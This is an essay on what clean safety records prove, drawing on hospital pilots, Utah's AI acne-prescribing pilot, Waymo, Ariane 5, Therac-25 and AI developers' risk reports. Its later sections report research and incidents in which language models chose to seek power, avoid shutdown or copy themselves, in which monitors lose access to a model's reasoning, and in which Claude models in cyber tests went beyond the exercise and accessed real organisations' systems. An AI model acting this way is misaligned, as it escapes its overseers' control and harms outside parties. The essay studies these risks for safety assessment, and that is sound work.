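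Patients may also be the wrong thing to count. If the feed breaks down for an afternoon, the failure affects everyone on the ward at once, so 2,000 patients aren't 2,000 independent chances to discover the problem. If the feed breaks down once every three years on average, a 60-day pilot has about a 5% chance of including a breakdown, however many patients the wards treat. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a similar problem with self-driving cars, whose software may not perform independently from one mile to the next.

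### The rule of three

After a clean pilot, the hospital has to reason in the other direction. It knows that *n* uses produced no failure and wants to know how high *p* could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

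$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a pilot records no failures among *n* patients, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 patients, the bound is 0.15%. If staff would have noticed only a fraction *d* of the failures, the bound is 3/(*nd*), or 0.3% when *d* is one half. A hospital that treats 50,000 patients a year could then have 150 failures a year without contradicting its clean pilot.

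The true failure rate may be much lower than the 95% upper bound calculated from a clean record, or even zero. The calculation also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance of the rate being below the bound. If 20 hospitals each piloted an alarm whose failure rate equaled the bound, about one of them would have a clean record by luck, and that hospital would probably be the one to recommend the alarm to others.

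### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give some health information and upload photographs of their faces, and the system recommends a treatment. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, so the company needed special permission. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state uses such pilots to decide whether and how to change a rule. The results could therefore influence state law as well as later products.

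*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of review by doctors, each lighter than the last. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. Doctors then review the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and a weekly sample after that.

If the doctors found no errors among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. After 500 patients with no errors, it would be about 0.6%. KSL reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make the total 600 and the bound 0.5%. These figures assume that the doctors detect every error. If they caught only half, the bounds would double.

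In the state's own description, which differs in some details from the press reports, two doctors independently approve each prescription in the first stage. A pilot can move to lighter review without a spotless record, but it must show at least 95% agreement between the doctors and the AI, and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that keeps the AI from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected.

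With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%. But a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two good doctors may choose different creams. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to compare the AI's disagreement rate with the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

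The record on hard stops does have to be clean, but only patients who should trigger one count as exposure. If 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant and the AI correctly blocks all of them, the upper bound on the share of pregnant patients it would miss is still 26%. (With so few patients, the exact equation is better than the rule of three, which gives 30%.) Testers can use made-up cases of pregnant patients instead of waiting for more to sign up, and Utah's officials try to make a product fail before they approve it.

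A second doctor should improve the detection rate. If each doctor catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%. However, both see the same photographs and the same answers, so if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, neither doctor is likely to find out.

Utah relies on much more than these numbers. The AI can choose only from a short list of low-risk topical treatments. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to human review. Outside auditors examine the system's decisions, and patients can speak to a doctor for free at any hour. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Even so, the state's medical board has raised concerns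 about how officials supervise the prescribing pilots.

The choice of acne probably matters most. The state is less willing to test a use if mistakes would do serious harm or be hard to undo. A 0.6% error rate might be tolerable for skin creams but would be alarming for chemotherapy.

Utah has also tightened a threshold in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group with only 10 prescriptions could have moved to lighter review along with the rest. A clean record over 10 prescriptions leaves an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, compared with about 1.2% over 250.

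In the last stage of a pilot like Nolla's, the state wants doctors to check at least 10% of prescriptions. If these checks were the only way to find errors, 5,000 prescriptions checked at that minimum rate would provide about as much evidence as 500 prescriptions if doctors checked every one. Patients' complaints may reveal some errors in the unchecked prescriptions.

### When no trial is long enough

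Some systems must be more reliable than any practical trial could demonstrate, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For software that keeps an aircraft in the air, engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this. With 10,000 copies running day and night, that would take 34 years.

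Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers can't simply assume the failures are unrelated. To confirm it, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which would take as long as testing the whole system. The two Utah doctors looking at the same photographs are a smaller example of this problem.

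Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If we know almost nothing about a system except that it has run for some time without failing, it has about even odds of running for the same length of time again without failing.

To see why, suppose failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, so that the chance of surviving for a time *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). Suppose also that every value of *λ* seemed equally plausible before the trial. After a clean trial of length *t*, each value has a weight proportional to *e*^(−*λt*). The chance of surviving a further time *s* is the weighted average

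$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

This probability equals one half when *s* = *t*. A hospital that has treated 2,000 patients without a failure has an even chance of treating the next 2,000 without one, a 90% chance for the next 222, and a 99% chance for only the next 20. In Utah, if the first stage of 100 patients had no failures, there would be a one-in-five chance that the next 400 would have none either.

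The result holds only if the failure rate is constant, so the system and the way people use it must stay the same. Assuming near-total ignorance at the start is also often too pessimistic. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and engineers may have good reasons to trust a simple mechanism they understand well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts. But a modest trial adds little to it, so anyone who is extremely confident after one must have had most of that confidence before it.

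An organisation can respond by expanding slowly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages, with each period of safe driving supporting a somewhat bolder prediction about the next. This puts fewer people at risk early on, when the developers know least about how safe the cars are.

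In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (about 3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving constantly at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would mean driving 8.8 billion miles.

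### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence because injury crashes are common enough to give a reliable estimate of their rate. Suppose, for example, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance would typically move the 180 by about 13, so the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 79% to 85% fewer crashes. The analysis is Waymo's own and depends on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison, but that choice would have to be badly wrong to account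 for the whole difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their standard, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo's software could hardly have prevented this, but excluding such crashes requires judging who was at fault. If one death counts, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which is 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles.

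Some of Waymo's best-known problems have barely affected its injury-crash rate. In December 2025, it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases, some after an update that was supposed to fix the problem. None of these cases injured anyone, so they added nothing to the rate. The district knew about them because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In a city without these cameras, the same failures might have gone unnoticed.

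On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

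An average over all driving can hide a high crash risk in an uncommon situation. Suppose Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in a situation that accounts for one in 1,000 human injury crashes. Waymo's overall advantage would shrink only from 82% to about 81%. Measuring the risk in that situation requires counting how often the cars encounter it. If they encounter a certain kind of road closure once in a million miles, 270 million miles include about 270 closures. A clean record in all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.1% per closure.

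The evidence on common crashes still stands. If the 82% figure is roughly right, Waymo's cars have spared many people an injury, and a city that banned them over a few incidents without injuries could have more injuries as a result. But if the specification for the next version required only a low injury-crash rate, it would not address the school bus incidents.

The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad give the example of software that monitors a self-driving car and intervenes when it detects danger. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the software intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", a reader couldn't tell whether none, some or all of them were missed dangers. By the method used above, the upper bound on the rate of missed dangers would be 6 per 100,000 decisions if there were none and 18 if there were four. Salako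 and Muhammad found that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

Such a log can also be hard to fill in correctly. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. As with selective labels, the decision to brake prevents engineers from observing what would have happened otherwise, so they have to reconstruct it by simulation.

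### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers can give a language model the same query repeatedly and see how its answers vary, which they could not do with a car in real traffic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used repeated queries to predict failures that had not appeared in a test.

They call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that gets a refusal nearly every time may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* queries is

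$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the detection formula with a different probability for each use. If a million people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get one.

A small test is unlikely to include the most dangerous queries that people will eventually send, so Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous those will be. They measure the elicitation probability of every test query and extrapolate from the ten highest. Let *qₙ* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log(−log *qₙ*) increases linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger *n*.

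This means −log *qₙ* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is three-quarters.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

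A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, and so would miss the trend in the measured probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using software to write the queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size, deployment size and model they tried, 72% were that close. Some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and it is safer to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

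Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which researchers can read directly from the model's calculations. The same instructions in different words would be just as useful to a real user. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

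They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions a business might give it, such as to act as a health assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently when given real work.

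The method depends on test queries coming from the same source as later ones. Jones and colleagues note that this may not hold when attackers adapt to a model or people find new uses for it. The line also has to stay straight beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries. Because the line is based on only ten values, one unusual query can shift it considerably.

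Other researchers make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create a deliberately unsafe version. This version gives harmful answers often enough to study, and the researchers adjust for how much less likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

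Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an answer so long that it wastes a lot of computing power. The last kind has a probability of one in 1,000, but each step has a probability of one in ten, which is easier to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated their prompts artificially and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

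By contrast, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations is realistic, but there are never enough conversations for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the detection formula, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

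## When does a safe record carry over to the next system?

The rule of three and similar calculations apply to one system in one kind of use. Organisations often want to use a clean record to justify something different, such as a new version, a new setting or a cheaper design without some of the old precautions. They have good reason to try, because otherwise they would have to show that every new version is safe from scratch.

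An argument from past safe use assumes that the next system matches the old one in every way that affects the danger, and that people will use it under the same conditions and with the same safeguards. The hospital alarm's safe pilot would be weak evidence that the alarm would be safe with a newly trained model, in a children's ward, or in a ward without the experienced nurses who had quietly made up for its faults.

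People usually notice when they replace a system, but they can more easily overlook a change in its surroundings. In two of the best-known software accidents, the fault already existed in an earlier system that had seemed safe.

### Ariane 5: old software on a new flight path

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after lift-off on its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one backup. Their design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, which was still in service.

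The failure happened in six steps:

1. Each unit contained an alignment program, which finds the directions of gravity and north before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds.
2. The program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than engineers had expected.
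3. The program tried to convert the number to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed, and the code had no protection against this error.
4. The backup unit shut down. The active unit, running the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which processed them as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
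6. The rocket turned sharply, the force of the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system went off.

There were sensible reasons for some of the decisions behind this. More than ten years earlier, engineers had let the alignment program keep running after lift-off so that an earlier Ariane could quickly resume its countdown after a late hold. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Board presumed that they hadn't wanted to change something that worked well. Leaving working software alone is often wise, since most of the software failures behind the FDA's device recalls came from changes made after the software was first released.

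Engineers had also identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed the three would stay within safe limits. The variable related to horizontal speed did stay within those limits on Ariane 4. The rocket's flight path kept the value small, so no number of Ariane 4 flights could have exposed the fault.

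Someone could have found the problem by checking the number against Ariane 5's planned flight path. But the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the requirements and specification for the units. The supplier tested the units for environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested them with the movements of an Ariane 5 launch. According to the Board, such a test could have been done on the ground with simulated signals and would have exposed the fault.

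The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, using software models instead of the two real units. It had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already. The Board accepted the technical reasons but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or "previous use on Ariane 4", had validated the units.

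In NASA's terms, the units passed verification but would have failed validation. Their shutdown also followed the specification, which required a unit to stop its processor after any error of this kind because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which would leave the other unit working. But both units ran the same software and had the same faults, so the backup gave no protection.

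The Board recommended including flight path data in specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would have to handle. Its account of the cause is unusually well supported because investigators recovered both units and reproduced the failure in simulations.

### Therac-25: the protection that hid a fault

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines.

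In one of these accidents, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The software did not register part of the change, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. The same fault injured another patient a few weeks later, and both patients died.

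According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the earlier Therac-20 had the same software error, but it also had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from firing when the settings are unsafe. Leveson and Turner say a physicist in Chicago found the error after the Tyler accidents. Fuses and breakers on his centre's Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever new students began to use it, then caused no trouble for months. The students corrected their entries in unusual ways, some of which triggered the fault. Nobody had been hurt, so the blown fuses had probably seemed only a nuisance.

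The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It isn't clear how much the Therac-20's record influenced the decision, but the record showed no overdoses, and anyone who looked at it could easily have concluded that the extra hardware was unnecessary. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, partly on the grounds that testing and field use had already reduced them. A later analysis called for ten hardware changes, most significantly interlocks, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*.

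A record of harm describes the software and its safeguards together. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam 50 times a year and the interlocks stop it every time. There will be no injuries until someone removes the interlocks. To learn how much the interlocks contribute, the manufacturer would have to count how often they stop a beam.

Leveson and Turner thought it fairly unusual for a coding error to cause such accidents. They wrote that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions. Ariane 5 fits that description fairly well. Hardware protection may also be less independent than it looks. In *The Therac-25*, a review 30 years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that companies still use.

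### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have rules for this kind of argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems that first appeared in 1998, lets them rely on a component's history if they can show that it is "proven in use". The main conditions are that:

- the component has a clearly restricted and specified function
- the evidence comes from a specific configuration of it
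- the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough
- documents show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the level of safety required

If the conditions of use differ, engineers must analyse and test the effects of the difference. A statistical argument also needs a reliable way to detect failures.

Under these rules, the Ariane 5 team would have had to examine the new flight path before relying on the record of earlier flights. The Therac-20's record would have counted only for software used with interlocks. A general-purpose AI model could hardly qualify, because people use it for almost anything. Each newly trained version is also a new configuration, even if the company keeps the name.

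Confidence in a changed system can be a matter of degree, whereas a component either qualifies under the standard or doesn't. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini studied how to release self-driving cars in stages. They started with the confidence that engineers already have from a system's design and testing, and let safe operation add to it. Salako and Muhammad describe related research suggesting that operation before a change can strengthen claims about the new version while data on that version are still scarce. Some of these results depend on having reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

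A simplified example shows the idea. Before the pilot, engineers think there is a 10% chance that version 1 of the hospital alarm has a dangerous fault, which would show up in one use in 1,000. The alarm then completes 3,000 uses without a failure. A faulty alarm would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Call this remaining probability *f*. If the work on version 2 has a probability *g* of introducing a new dangerous fault, and doesn't remove any old one, the probability that version 2 has a fault is

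$$f+(1-f)\,g$$

| Chance that the change introduces a fault | Chance that version 2 has a fault, without version 1's record | Chance that version 2 has a fault, with version 1's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 46.0% | 40.3% |

Version 1's record removes most of the doubt about version 2 when the change is small, but makes little difference when the change is large. A pilot ten times as long would lower the last figure only from 40.3% to 40.0%. For a large change, the engineers would learn more by examining the change or by using version 2 cautiously. They also have to estimate *g*, which is easier for a new screen layout than for a newly trained model.

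### When a model is safe because it isn't able enough

Before an AI model can cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes, it has to attempt something harmful, be able to carry it out and get past the safeguards. A clean record could mean that any one of these conditions wasn't met. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million tasks, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001. If its successor makes attempts equally often but succeeds in one of every 100, the expected number is 10. The first model would almost certainly have a clean record, even though it was as likely to attempt harm as its successor.

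In an October 2026 review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave its best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR described its review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

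If METR is right, the favourable judgment applies only while the models stay limited. Failed attempts could still be informative, like the Therac-20's blown fuses, if someone records them. But a more capable model might be better at hiding its attempts. Requirements that rely on reading a model's visible reasoning become less effective as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

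Anthropic treats a safe record as relevant to later models but not sufficient. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the newer ones. The others rest on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, on details of the models' actual training, and on tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that it had committed to a new sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on difficult and subjective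 judgments of ability.

Judging whether a safe record carries over to the next system has become harder. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not negligible risk from Claude Opus 4, partly because they doubted that it could reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. One reason they gave was that the model became unreliable on very complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that claim and agreed that the risk was low.

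By February 2026, Anthropic's best model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomy. Because those tests could no longer find the model's limits, any argument that depended on those limits was hard to maintain, and Anthropic judged the model's ability to automate research mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

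None of these reviewers thought the models of the time were highly dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible if the hardest problems appear only when models become more capable than their human supervisors.

### Tests without the usual safeguards

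A recent test shows how much a model's record can depend on its surroundings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

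Anthropic had already found four incidents in its own tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

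Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out only 9.2 million of them, and many of those had nothing to do with hacking. AISI's 43 runs are a small sample but much better evidence of what Mythos 5 does when it has a hacking task, internet access and no safeguards.

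Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards would add protection. It also points out that in its own four incidents the models kept to the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. This is a reasonable defence of the record in ordinary use, but it doesn't cover a customer who gives a later model more freedom and turns off some of those safeguards because nothing has gone wrong so far.

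An organisation can also be mistaken about which safeguards it has. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The blog post on the risk report links this gap to a worse retrospective rating for some chemical and biological risks. Before the disclosure, anyone who attributed the lack of disasters to the classifier would have overestimated its role.

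### What successive versions share

Two versions of an AI model can have much in common, since the same company often trains them by similar methods, on much of the same data, and watches for the same problems. In 2025, METR accepted that the assessment of Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, after seeing confidential information about how the two differed. METR (2026) gave some weight to the history of a later model, Opus 4.6, and would have been less confident if that model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

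In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support what they call the continuity hypothesis. They argue that the bad behaviour became widely known while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and incompetent at covering their tracks. If ability grows gradually, developers should usually see clumsy versions of a dangerous behaviour before competent ones. They can then correct the next model, or at least write a requirement for it.

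This is a good reason to take small incidents seriously, but progress that is gradual overall can still be sudden in one field. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge underestimating how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the score on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers rose from 50.3% for Mythos 5 to 62.8% for an internal model that Anthropic considered only slightly more capable overall.

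The amount of new code is a poor guide to the size of a change. Ariane 5 used nearly the same software as Ariane 4, and the dangerous change was in the flight path. Engineers assessing a new AI model would need to ask whether it can do things its predecessor never did, or will meet situations its predecessor never met. A slightly better model with new access to a company's payment system may be a larger change than a much better one that can only answer questions.

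Companies can keep the steps small by giving a new model only the permissions its predecessor had, watching it for a while, and then adding internet access or longer tasks one at a time. If something goes wrong, staff will have a good idea which change to suspect. Ariane 5's engineers didn't have this option, because a rocket can't switch to a new flight path gradually. Their only safe way to test the new conditions was to simulate them on the ground.

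## How can a specification keep requirements that the pilot never tested?

The invented hospital's specification for version 2 doesn't mention a failure of the laboratory feed, because the pilot never recorded one. This omission is dangerous, as was the omission of the new flight path from Ariane 5's specification. Organisations have several ways to keep such requirements in a specification, which differ considerably in cost and in the quality of the evidence for them.

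### Looking for hazards before reading the data

The hospital could do a hazard analysis before anyone reads the pilot's results. People who have just seen a tidy log will probably find it harder to think of hazards that aren't in it, although the experiments on fixation didn't test this directly.

One method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed since 2004 by Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control something, whether or not any part has broken. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides it into three steps.

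The hospital's team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. A patient might die because help came too late, or be harmed because a nurse had left to answer a false alert. The team also draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In the diagram, monitors and the laboratory send data to the alarm, the alarm alerts a nurse, and the nurse treats the patient, whose condition then changes the data.

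In the second step, the team asks how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. For the alert, there are four main possibilities.

| How the alert can be unsafe | What might happen on the ward | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't come | A patient gets worse and nobody notices | The alarm must sound for at least a stated share of deteriorating patients |
| It comes needlessly | A nurse leaves a patient in distress to check on a stable one | False alerts must stay below a stated number per nurse per shift |
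| It comes too late | The patient already needs intensive care | The alarm must sound within a stated time after a patient starts to get worse |
| It ends too soon | A nurse silences it, means to visit, and gets called away | The alert must stay on the screen until someone records a visit |

The third step is to work out how each of these could happen. An alert might not reach anyone because a nurse's phone has a flat battery, the patient has moved to another ward, or laboratory results have stopped arriving and the software is still using yesterday's. The team can use the last possibility to write a requirement that they would not have found from the logs: "If a patient's data are too old to rely on, the alarm must tell ward staff within five minutes that it cannot assess that patient. It must never treat a missing result as normal."

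The analysis has now identified all four requirements missing from the hospital's specification without waiting for a failure on the wards, but it hasn't set any numerical limits. Clinicians have to decide how much delay is acceptable, and the pilot's field data can show how many false alerts nurses currently get.

Experiments are better evidence than invented examples, because a hazard is easy to find when the person who invented the example already knows about it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students compare STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and traces what would happen if it failed. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or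 aircraft collision avoidance.

| Method | Share of all the requirements students wrote | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

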